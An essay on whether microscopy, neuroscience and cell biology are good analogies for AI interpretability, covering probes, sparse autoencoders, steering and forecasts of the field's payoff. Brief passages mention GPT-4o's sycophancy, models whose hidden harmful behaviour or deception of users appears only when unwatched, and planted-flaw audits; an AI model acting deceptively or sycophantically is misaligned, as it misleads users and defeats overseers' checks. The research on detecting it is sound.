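# Neuroscience, Molecular Biology and Other Instrument-Driven Sciences as Analogies for AI Interpretability

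## What interpretability is and how comparisons with other sciences are used

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such networks. Mechanistic interpretability, the more ambitious part of the field, aims to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned.

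Nobody knows how far interpretability research will get, or how soon, so researchers and their critics argue from the history of other sciences. Some compare today's tools with the early microscope. Others point to neuroscience, psychiatry, brain-computer interfaces, recombinant DNA, drug design or the analysis of malicious software. These comparisons lead to very different forecasts, and readers need some vocabulary to judge them.

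### What a trained network consists of

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, a common program splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier text into each token's vector. The vector for "bat" may at first carry both the animal and the sport meanings, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token.

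A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They stay fixed afterward and set how strongly each part of the network responds to the parts before it. The network's activations are the values it computes from those weights for a given input, so they change with every prompt.

Nobody chooses a neural network's weights by hand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown." Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the procedure for language models. Developers start with random weights, supply a huge quantity of text and set a single task, predicting the next word. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. Further training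 then makes the model more likely to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Nobody has to write down how the model should add two numbers or recall a capital city, so there is no blueprint to consult afterwards.

Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, record every activation and repeat any run exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken this to a biologist who knew the precise reactions in every cell of the body. To identify what is missing, they use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Researchers know a network's machinery, matrix multiplication on computer chips, almost completely, but they mostly don't know its procedure.

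Studying a network one neuron, or simple unit, at a time does not explain the network. Keller and Eisenmann report that Steven Bills and colleagues used the model GPT-4 to write a short description of what each neuron in the smaller model GPT-2 responds to. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that tracked their behaviour well, with a correlation of 0.8 or higher, but the vast majority did not. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so there is no single concept to describe.

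### The tools, on one example

A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas should answer Austin. Reaching that answer seems to require identifying Texas, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Keller and Eisenmann report that Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues traced this case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, and found two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

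A *feature* is a pattern of activations that stands for something a person can name. Here the pattern for Texas, which is spread over many neurons, is a feature. A *circuit* is a set of connected features or components that carry out one identifiable computation, in this case the chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. To build one for Texas, they would run the model on many prompts, some involving Texas and some not, and save the activation vector x from one layer for each prompt. They would then fit a vector w and a number b so that w·x + b is positive for the Texas prompts and negative for the rest. In a study that Keller and Eisenmann describe, Lennart Bürger and colleagues used activations from layer 12 of the model Llama-3-8B to sort true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.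 Keller and Eisenmann conclude that the model determines truth by its middle layers. This goes a little too far, because a probe shows that the information is available at that layer but not whether later layers use it.

A probe requires the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) removes that need by re-expressing activations as a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. The standard version computes f = ReLU(Ax + a), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and f has many more entries than x. It then rebuilds the original as x′ = Df + d. Training adjusts A, a, D and d to make x′ close to x while penalising the total size of the entries in f, so that most of them stay at zero. Each column of D is then a candidate feature. Ideally, one feature is active for Texas and little else, but a person still has to look at the examples and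 name it.

The remaining tools change the network while it runs. *Ablation* means removing or silencing a component to see what changes. If the traced circuit is correct, silencing the Texas feature should stop the network from answering "Austin". *Steering* means adding a multiple of a chosen vector v to the activations x, giving x + cv, where c sets the strength. Subtracting the Texas vector and adding one for California should move the answer towards "Sacramento".

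Quanta Magazine reports that models often contain many independent clusters of components that do the same job, and that researchers have switched off one part and seen other parts take over its function. An ablation that does not change a model's behavior therefore does not prove that the ablated component was unused.

### Observing, predicting, controlling, explaining

Talk of "understanding" a network conflates four achievements, and researchers can have some of them without the others. Observing means recording what happens inside the network. Predicting means knowing in advance what it will do, controlling means getting it to do what we want, and explaining means giving the reason for its behaviour in terms of its parts and how they work together.

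Everyday life has examples of observation, prediction, control and explanation each occurring alone. Someone who records a radio broadcast in a language she doesn't speak has observed every sound in it but can do nothing more with it. A holidaymaker with a tide table can predict high water to within minutes without knowing anything about the moon or being able to change the tide. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, gave Quanta Magazine an example of control: a gardener waters a tomato plant, weeds around it and gets tomatoes without seeing its cells or knowing how it works. Explanation alone is rarer, but earthquakes come close. Geologists can explain an earthquake afterwards by the slip of a fault under strain, though nobody watched the fault, forecast the day or could have stopped it.

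Interpretability researchers can observe a model with little effort, and training gives developers the kind of control a gardener has over a plant. A model's track record also allows some prediction, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare trust on that basis with trust in an oracle, because one has a reason to believe the answer but no account of how it came about. Explanation is harder to obtain, and it must do more than reproduce the model's outputs. A table that maps "Dallas" straight to "Austin" would give the same answer as the model and still be wrong about how the model reached it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation yields the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match the network's.

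Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that the four tend to occur together. They say researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, and that a good enough account of how the parts work together will let experts predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and intervene precisely. Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team identified a circuit that detects curves, spanning five early layers and about 50,000 weights, and found that it assembles simple edge detectors into lines and lines into curves. They checked this account against natural and synthetic images. One of them then followed the description to set the weights of a new network by hand, and it responded much as the original had.

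A working copy built from an explanation is about the best evidence for that explanation, because a wrong one would be unlikely to yield a copy that works. But this copy covers one visual function in the early layers of an image classifier, and extending the result to a language model with billions of weights is conjecture.

Successfully controlling a model is weaker evidence for an explanation than one might expect, because an edit can work even if the explanation that suggested it is wrong. Researchers have pinpointed where a model seems to store a given fact by copying activations from one prompt into the model's processing of another. Yet, according to Quanta Magazine, editing somewhere else entirely can sometimes alter the same fact.

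### Sciences that run on instruments

An instrument-driven science advances mainly through new ways of observing rather than new theory. The physicist Freeman Dyson made the best-known case for the importance of such sciences, arguing against Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) presented scientific revolutions as changes in concepts. Dyson counted seven concept-driven revolutions in five hundred years, including Newton's and Darwin's, and about twenty driven by tools, such as the telescope and the X-ray diffraction that revealed the structure of DNA. He thought new concepts explain old things in new ways, while new tools lead to discoveries that then need explaining. In *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?* (2012), he took the historian Peter Galison as the representative of the tool-driven view.

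Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) tells the history of particle physics through its detectors. *What can particle physicists count on?* (Galison, 1999) summarises that history as a decades-long competition between two traditions. One made pictures with cloud chambers and bubble chambers, and could base a claim on a few very clear tracks. The other counted with Geiger counters and spark chambers, and based its claims on statistics. They merged only in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Interpretability has a somewhat similar division between tracing a circuit for a single prompt, which gives a kind of picture, and measuring a probe's accuracy over thousands of statements, which gives a count.

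A much-quoted line by the biologist Sydney Brenner ranks techniques ahead of discoveries, and discoveries ahead of ideas. In *Life sentences*, Brenner (2002) traced it to a talk he gave in Basel in March 1980 and found that the printed version had lost the word "interplay", which his notes had used of the three. In the same talk, he worried that young biologists saw parts of their subject in which material resources and logistics counted for more than ingenuity.

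Ashutosh Jogalekar, a chemist writing in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, suggests that some sciences rely more on tools than others because the systems they study are too complicated to theorise about from first principles, so progress comes from measuring them. He names neuroscience and genomics as fields with an enormous stock of facts and no general theory. Trained neural networks seem similar. If they are, researchers should be able to observe much more than they can explain, and new tools should for some time raise more questions than they answer.

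The philosopher Ian Hacking built *Representing and Intervening* (1983) around the difference between seeing more and being able to do something with what one sees. There must also be reasons to trust an instrument's images. The book's chapter *Microscopes* points out that even the ordinary light microscope does not work the way most people suppose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, part of Hacking's defence of such images is that it would be a preposterous coincidence if two quite different kinds of apparatus produced the same pattern of dots by error.

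Hacking's stronger test is manipulation. The idea came from a friend who was looking for fractional electric charges and altered the charge on a ball of niobium by spraying it with positrons or electrons. "If you can spray them then they are real," Hacking concluded, in a passage that Galison (1986) quotes in his review of the book. Hacking's full criterion is stricter than this, and holds that physicists may be sure of electrons because they regularly build devices that use the known properties of electrons to investigate something else.

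Galison thought this too strict. Carl Anderson photographed a positron's track in 1932, and other laboratories soon confirmed the discovery, before anyone could produce positrons on demand.

Both positions apply to features, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe as unseen entities that researchers must posit, like subatomic particles. Under Hacking's criterion, steering a model with a Texas vector and getting the expected answer is a first step toward accepting the feature, but researchers must also be able to rely on it as an instrument for finding out other things about the network. Galison's objection allows researchers to accept a feature on observation alone if several independent methods converge on it.

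### Two payoffs

Advocates expect interpretability to help make AI systems safe in two quite different ways. One is alignment science, which uses experiments on models to learn how their goals and behaviour arise. The other is deployment assurance, meaning evidence strong enough to certify that a particular model is safe to release.

Kästner and Crook argue that assurance requires knowing how a system works inside, because testing cannot cover every input it might meet. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple with a paper label reading "phone" as a phone. They write that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this, but that the failure was easy to explain and anticipate once researchers had found neurons that respond to both images and written words. A similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport would be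 dangerous.

The CLIP result is good small-scale alignment science, or at least good science of the same type, because it provides a general lesson about how such models work that remains useful even if it covers only a small part of one model. Certifying CLIP would have required confidence that no comparably serious surprises remained, and a handful of explained neurons cannot give that. Kästner and Crook recognize this and ask for "holistic" explanations that capture a model's entire functional structure, a standard that the curve circuit is very far from meeting.

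A slow, basic science could therefore serve alignment science well while contributing little to assurance. In alignment science, partial findings accumulate, researchers can pick convenient models to study, and a wrong hypothesis wastes some months of work. Assurance concerns one specific model, must be finished before that model's release date, and largely consists of showing that something is absent. Partial explanations are poorly suited to this task because, as Quanta Magazine notes, models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same problem. The Dallas circuit, for example, does not support firm conclusions about a differently worded question.

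Assurance might also be possible without explanation. A probe that detected false statements reliably enough on the inputs that matter would be valuable to a developer even if nobody knew why it worked.

### What an analogy has to get right

Researchers compare interpretability with other sciences to borrow methods, choose research strategies and make forecasts about the field, and only the forecasting is disputed. Keller and Eisenmann point out that the linear probe is essentially the same technique as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists use to decode brain scans. The only likeness Kästner and Crook claim between interpretability and the life sciences is in research strategy.

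To forecast by analogy, a forecaster picks a reference class, say the sciences that gained a powerful new instrument for studying a complex system, and assumes interpretability will take about as long as they did to get from the instrument to reliable control. The forecast depends heavily on the class chosen, since neuroscience suggests a long wait and molecular biology a shorter one. The inference is sound only if whatever set the pace in the earlier science is also present in interpretability. If a neighbour's kitchen took a year to rebuild because ten months went to waiting for a permit, a homeowner who needs no permit learns little from that about how long her own will take. A difference in tile colour, however, would not affect the estimate.

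Suppose a science took T years, one obstacle accounted for a share s of that time, and a new field gets past that obstacle k times faster. The new field would then take T(1 − s + s/k) years. If the older science took 100 years, perfect access to what it studied would shorten that only to 80 years if poor access caused 20% of the delay, but to 10 years if it caused 90%. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that obstacles come one after another, which is rarely true of real research. Two people can agree that neural networks are far easier to observe than brains and still disagree by decades about how long interpretability will take, because they assume different values of s.

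Networks are made of numbers and brains of cells, but anyone who cites this difference therefore needs to explain which cause of delay it removes. Differences can also put interpretability at a disadvantage. For example, a finding about one network may lose much of its practical value when the developer replaces that network, whereas a discovery about the human cell will still hold next year.

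## The view that interpretability is at the stage of the early microscope

On this view, interpretability is roughly where biology was soon after the invention of the microscope. Researchers have begun to see previously unseen structures but can't yet do much with them, and both are normal for a science that young. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made the case that most later versions build on. Chris Olah worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude.

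### Three claims modelled on cell theory

Olah and colleagues argue that several sciences began when a new tool let people see the world at a finer scale. The microscope led to cell biology, and X-ray crystallography helped start molecular biology. These tools changed what scientists studied as well as how precisely they could study it, so cell biology is a different inquiry from careful zoology. In 2020, most interpretability researchers wanted a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues instead proposed spending thousands of hours studying single neurons and the weights between them.

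In 1839 the German physiologist Theodor Schwann stated an early cell theory in three claims. Two survive in modern biology: the cell is the basic unit of living things, and each cell is both an entity in its own right and a building block. The third, that cells form freely, the way crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues followed Schwann's format with three claims of their own, accepting that some might also be wrong. They claim that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. They call the third claim universality.

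Most of their evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier whose curve circuit Kästner and Crook later used as their main example. They give seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. Images optimised to excite one of these neurons show curves. Photographs that excite it strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and artificial curves excite it only near that angle. If someone rotates a photograph, the neuron's response gradually fades and the detector for the next angle starts to respond. The other three arguments are based on the network's weights. Two are the assembly process and the hand-set copy that Kästner and Crook describe, and the third is that the neurons that use the curve detectors' output detect shapes such as circles and spirals.

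High-low frequency detectors are better evidence for the microscope comparison than curve detectors are. These neurons in image classifiers respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which probably helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Someone might have predicted that an image classifier would contain curve detectors, but hardly anyone would have predicted these. An instrument for exploring is most useful when it reveals things nobody thought to test for.

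The evidence for universality was much thinner, and Olah and colleagues call it anecdotal. They had seen curve and high-low frequency detectors in a few different image models. The claim matters because, if it is mostly false, interpretability researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that developers stop replacing them every year. Olah and colleagues compare this to a biology in which every species had cells with completely different parts, so that biologists had to study a few important species one at a time.

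*Zoom In* also likens interpretability to what Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, where researchers agree neither on what to study nor on how to judge results. Some researchers wanted to judge interpretability work by benchmarks and others by user studies. Olah and colleagues suggested the standard of natural science, under which researchers make small claims that an experiment can refute. For example, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights. Such claims cover very little of a model's behaviour. Olah and colleagues expect that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about whole models down into statements about circuits, but a few circuits in an image classifier are weak evidence for that.

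"Zoom In" identified polysemantic neurons, which respond to several different things, as the biggest obstacle to understanding networks. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships. The paper suggested that networks pack many features into few neurons to save space, which it called superposition. Sparse autoencoders later became the standard way to separate those features.

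Nick Cammarata, the second author of *Zoom In*, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, thinks the field misread this evidence. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his estimate, from preliminary audits of the openly available language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of the "poles" of its neurons (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. If that is right, the first claim of *Zoom In* is stronger than Cammarata and his coauthors believed when they wrote it. Mowshowitz considers the work solid but the reaction to it excessive, and says the often-repeated jump from 1.7% to 90% interpretable neurons rests on figures that are not comparable. Ball, in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, is excited by the result but warns that Cammarata may be wrong about it or about what it means.

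### The biology of language models

Olah (2021), in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, extends the comparison from cells to whole organisms. He likens researchers who open up a network to early anatomists performing the first dissections, but on an alien species. Networks have weight patterns that resemble tissues and specialised areas that resemble brain regions. Similar features arise in separately trained models, much as dolphins and bats evolved echolocation independently. He once doubted that the link to neuroscience was more than superficial, but changed his mind because his team kept finding things inside networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains.

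Some of these analogies are useful to researchers. Biologists who study how genes switch one another on and off look for recurring wiring patterns, or motifs, and Olah reports that one motif can simplify circuits in the early layers of image models by as much as 50 times. Other analogies fail. Many of the biologists' classic methods, for example, assume that each gene connects to few others, whereas neurons in a network usually connect to very many. Olah asks readers to take the whole list with a big grain of salt, and adds that interpretability differs from neuroscience in important ways, including that researchers can access every weight.

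Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable stand-in for part of the network, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and used it to map which features influenced which others as the model produced a given answer. They treated each map as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in the real model. The Dallas example comes from this work.

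In another example, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" by ending the second with "rabbit". Working backwards from "rabbit", the researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model planned the rhyme in advance, although one might expect a model trained to predict the next word to improvise until the end of the line and then pick a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". In a related test, steering at any other position did not affect the last word. The researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

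Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they call a biased sample, and even in these the method captures only a small fraction of what the model does. A quarter would be a respectable yield for a new instrument, but it is far too low for certifying a model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of a hidden dangerous tendency and that an inspection would catch it a quarter of the time, with no false alarms. A clean inspection would lower the chance only to about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that if their present methods found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only very modest evidence of safety.

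Members of the team also describe their work in biological terms. According to Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*, Josh Batson, the corresponding author, told MIT Technology Review that the work is "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike mathematics or physics. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen explains that researchers switch off parts of a model to see what stops working, as they would when studying a mouse but rarely when studying a program. In a later talk, *Interpretability*, Batson (2026) compares an untrained network to a physical system and a trained one to a biological system full of evolutionary accidents. He admits that the field lacks a strong theory of why particular structures arise.

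Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares interpretability to a hospital scanner rather than a microscope. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he calls for an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of revealing tendencies to deceive or seek power, among other flaws. Developers would scan a model, treat it and scan it again. This is a much stronger promise than the one in *Zoom In*, and Amodei gives a timetable of five to ten years. He acknowledges that a gap remains between theory and practical value. His best evidence that it is closing is an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with help from interpretability tools.

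A radiologist can read an MRI scan because doctors have already matched thousands of scans to the diseases that patients turned out to have. Interpretability has no such library, which weakens the comparison with MRI. Deliberately planting flaws in models is a sensible way to start building one. Coverage of models' features is also poor. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and thinks that even a small model may have a billion or more.

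### A workspace inside the model

The most ambitious recent observation, from July 2026, takes its central idea from neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that most of the brain's work happens in separate specialised processes, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have developed something with a similar function.

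Their tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation vector h would change the vectors in the final layer, at the same position in the text and at all later ones. They average the results over a thousand prompts to get one matrix J per layer. Applying J to h, followed by the model's usual output step, gives a ranked list of words that h tends to make the model output, now or later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

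When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the workspace, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could reveal hidden harmful behaviour. They also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and ablating the new workspace contents largely undid the improvement. This is a better test than most steering experiments because the researchers used their account of the model to predict that a new training method would work, and it did.

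The lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Several parts of the brain theory, such as signals that loop back to the processors that sent them, have no clear counterpart in these models. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) nonetheless see "several points of close similarity" with the human workspace. The two neuroscientists helped develop the theory, so they are well placed to judge the resemblance but not neutral about it. They also exchanged drafts and queries with the Anthropic team during the work.

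Interpretability researchers can borrow ideas from neuroscience, whereas early microscopists had no neighbouring science to borrow the idea of a cell from. Borrowing may save researchers time, or it may lead them to see what the borrowed theory predicts.

### From Hooke to penicillin

*Zoom In* ends by recounting that microscopes languished for about fifty years until the English scientist Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Olah and colleagues conclude that people may not take a qualitative result seriously even though it later changes the world. But those fifty years came before Hooke's book, and practical benefits took much longer than that to arrive after it.

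The "cells" in the drawings Hooke published in 1665 were the empty walls of dead cork tissue, and he did not know that living things are made of cells. Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, made tiny single lenses that outperformed most microscopes of his time, and in 1676 he described bacteria to the Royal Society. He kept his best methods to himself, and few people could match his observations for over a century.

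Ordinary microscopes with several lenses blurred the image and surrounded it with coloured fringes. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister, a London wine merchant, published a way of combining lenses that reduced both faults. By the end of that decade, Schwann and the botanist Matthias Schleiden had proposed cell theory. Better lenses were not enough to show how cells form. Schwann wrongly thought they formed much as crystals do, and it took until the 1850s for Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow to persuade biologists that cells come from the division of other cells.

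Seeing the cause of a disease was also not enough to establish it. In 1854 the Italian anatomist Filippo Pacini saw the cholera bacterium in the intestines of people who had died of the disease and blamed the bacterium for it, but hardly anyone took notice. That year in London, the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to a water pump by working out where the victims lived, without identifying any organism. The German physician Robert Koch won the argument for germs in the following decades. He stained bacteria with dyes to make them stand out, grew them in pure cultures and used them to give animals the disease, starting with anthrax in 1876. This is close to Hacking's test, since Koch could use the bacteria to produce an effect.

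Doctors then needed ways to prevent and treat infections. Some came quickly. Surgeons had begun to disinfect wounds in the 1860s, and a rabies vaccine followed in 1885 and a treatment for diphtheria in the 1890s. Drugs took longer. Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882, but the first antibiotic that worked against it, streptomycin, came in 1943. Microscopy did help unexpectedly with one drug, through the dyes used to stain samples. Paul Ehrlich reasoned that if a dye could stick to a microbe and leave human tissue alone, a poison might do the same, and his search led to the syphilis drug Salvarsan in 1910. But Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 when he saw, without a microscope, that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. Doctors first treated a patient with the purified drug in 1941, 265 years after Leeuwenhoek's letter.

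An optimist could fairly reply that most of this delay had little to do with microscopes. For much of the eighteenth century hardly anyone worked on the problem, and progress was fast once good lenses, dyes and cultures were all available. Interpretability has many more researchers, who can share tools in an afternoon. The history is still a reason not to expect control soon after the first good pictures, because at each stage a sharper image would not have supplied what was missing.

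Microscopes also misled people. In 1868 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley announced that he had found a primitive living slime in samples from the Atlantic seabed. A few years later a chemist on the research ship HMS Challenger found that it was a mineral deposit, formed by the alcohol used to preserve the samples. Sparse autoencoders have had similar problems. Alexander recounts in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* that different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring or to text with no logical connection to God. The maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

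### What better seeing changed in modern cell biology

Modern cell imaging is a useful second case because biology by then had good theories and many ways of intervening. Osamu Shimomura isolated green fluorescent protein from a jellyfish in 1962. It became a practical tool only after Douglas Prasher cloned its gene and Martin Chalfie's group showed, in 1994, that other organisms could make the protein and would glow. Biologists could then attach it to almost any protein and watch that protein move in a living cell. Microscopes had been good enough during those three decades, but biologists had lacked the gene.

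Fluorescent proteins soon became everyday lab tools. Biologists use them to check within days whether a gene is active, and drug companies use glowing cells to screen large numbers of compounds. The practical effect is large, but it is indirect and hard to separate from everything else that speeds up research. These tags resemble probes more than sparse autoencoders, because the biologist has to choose in advance which protein to follow.

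Super-resolution microscopy is the purer example of seeing more. Conventional light microscopes cannot separate objects closer together than about 200 nanometres, and several groups found ways around that limit between the 1990s and 2006. In 2013 Xiaowei Zhuang's laboratory used one of these methods to discover that nerve fibres contain evenly spaced rings of the protein actin, about 190 nanometres apart, which nobody had expected. This is the kind of result hoped for in *Zoom In*. But it is hard to name a treatment that exists because of super-resolution microscopy, even though biologists already had the theories and the drug industry that Hooke's generation lacked. The method is still young, though, and basic discoveries can take decades to reach patients.

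### Potts's replies to the sceptics

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, defends interpretability with less reliance on the microscope analogy. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he responds to the claim that networks are too complex to understand by noting that they are closed, deterministic systems that we built, and that biologists aren't discouraged by a harder task. To people who think AI should advance by trial and error, he replies that engineers need theories too, as structural engineers need models of wind. He also argues that interpretability has already led to improvements. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysis to find a better image classifier, and studies of how models track the position of words helped developers build models that accept very long texts.

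Potts discusses safety last, calling it the "hardest-hitting item", and concedes most of it. He thinks interpretability has not come close to making AI safer, and he has no success story to offer. His example is from 2025, when GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI found the causes by informal analysis and fixed them by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible circuit.

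Potts weakens his argument by using two definitions of interpretability. When he defends its contribution to better models, he counts informal analysis of how networks learn, so by that definition the repair of GPT-4o was a success for interpretability. But he wants a circuit or a set of activations when he discusses safety. The narrower definition is the relevant one for the microscope view, and it makes some of his examples of improvement doubtful as well.

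Potts also encourages discouraged colleagues with a list of fields that people once considered irrelevant: theoretical physics before the atomic bomb, number theory before modern encryption, information theory before digital communication, and neural networks until recently. These cases show that a lack of applications is a poor reason to abandon a field, but they are very little evidence of how likely an obscure field is to become important. If five of 100 obscure fields eventually prove important, a list drawn up afterwards contains only those five, while an obscure field chosen at random has only a 5% chance. Using Hooke's microscope as a precedent has the same problem, because we remember it for the cell biology that followed.

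A record of instruments that gave striking early pictures, including those that led nowhere, would help, but none seems to exist. Without one, the microscope analogy justifies giving interpretability money and time, since the cost is small and the possible gain large, but it cannot justify a plan that depends on the field succeeding by a certain date. Potts's own plan is consistent with this. He writes that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working.

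## The view that neuroscience shows how slow the payoff will be

Neuroscientists have had detailed drawings of neurons since the 1880s, and they still can't fully explain how a person recognises a face. Some sceptics of interpretability think neuroscience is a better precedent than the microscope, because the brain, like an AI model, is a large network that acquired much of its knowledge by learning. They mainly compare interpretability with systems neuroscience, which studies how groups of neurons produce perception, movement and decisions.

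Brains are hard to access, but this obstacle mostly disappears when the network is a file on a computer. The sceptics therefore base their argument on complexity, which a large model may share with a brain.

### Too large to summarise

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) class large models as complex systems in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Such systems have huge numbers of components with many weak, nonlinear connections, and the whole behaves in ways that a few components would not. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's choices neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect that AI models won't be explained component by component either, because they think the models' power comes from their complexity.

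They also argue that an advanced model is probably too large for a person to understand in full. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, or less than a kilobyte. An explanation of that length would be about a billion times smaller than the model, and if it captured what the model does, developers could presumably have built something far smaller. An explanation can be shorter if it leaves things out, but it would lose the unusual cases first, and those are often the dangerous ones. For example, a summary of how a self-driving car detects pedestrians might be right about nearly every street but omit how the car responds to a person in a carnival costume.

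The record they cite is discouraging. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed responsible for how the model did it. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded to other kinds. Interpretability researchers exposed many of these failures themselves, so the field does correct its errors, but that is not yet a practical benefit.

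The size argument is a sound argument against a short explanation of everything a model does. Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) illustrates this with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any short list would leave out rules that still matter a good deal. Much of what people know also consists of facts that no principle yields. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns tend to hold them, and one is red in a famous song.

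An explanation can be short and true if it covers less. The size argument implies that an explanation must be long if it has to match the model's outputs on every input the model can handle, but not if it only has to match them on a small set, such as questions about state capitals. Hendrycks and Hiscott need this point as much as their opponents do, because the method they prefer looks for a single pattern in a model that tracks, for instance, honesty, and such a pattern is a short description of one aspect of a terabyte of numbers.

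Whether the behaviours that matter for safety have compact mechanisms is a harder question, and the evidence is mixed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training data, then abruptly starts to handle new cases well. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as if a general rule had replaced the memorised examples. By contrast, *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (Zador, 2026) recounts an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a model on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The model predicted positions very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to infer the forces, the law of gravity it implied depended on which part of the data they examined. It had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb instead of Newton's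 law, which fits on one line.

A short account could expose a model's deception of its users if the deception came from one mechanism that checks whether anyone is watching, but it would miss most of it if the deception came from thousands of small habits. Nobody yet knows which is more likely in a large model.

### Systems that nobody can predict without running them

Peter Park's *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) argues from computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state, so the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. The solar system is reducible, because astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without stepping through every moment until then. Ecologists usually have no such shortcut. They may predict roughly which trees will make up a forest, but not which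 species will fill a particular gap.

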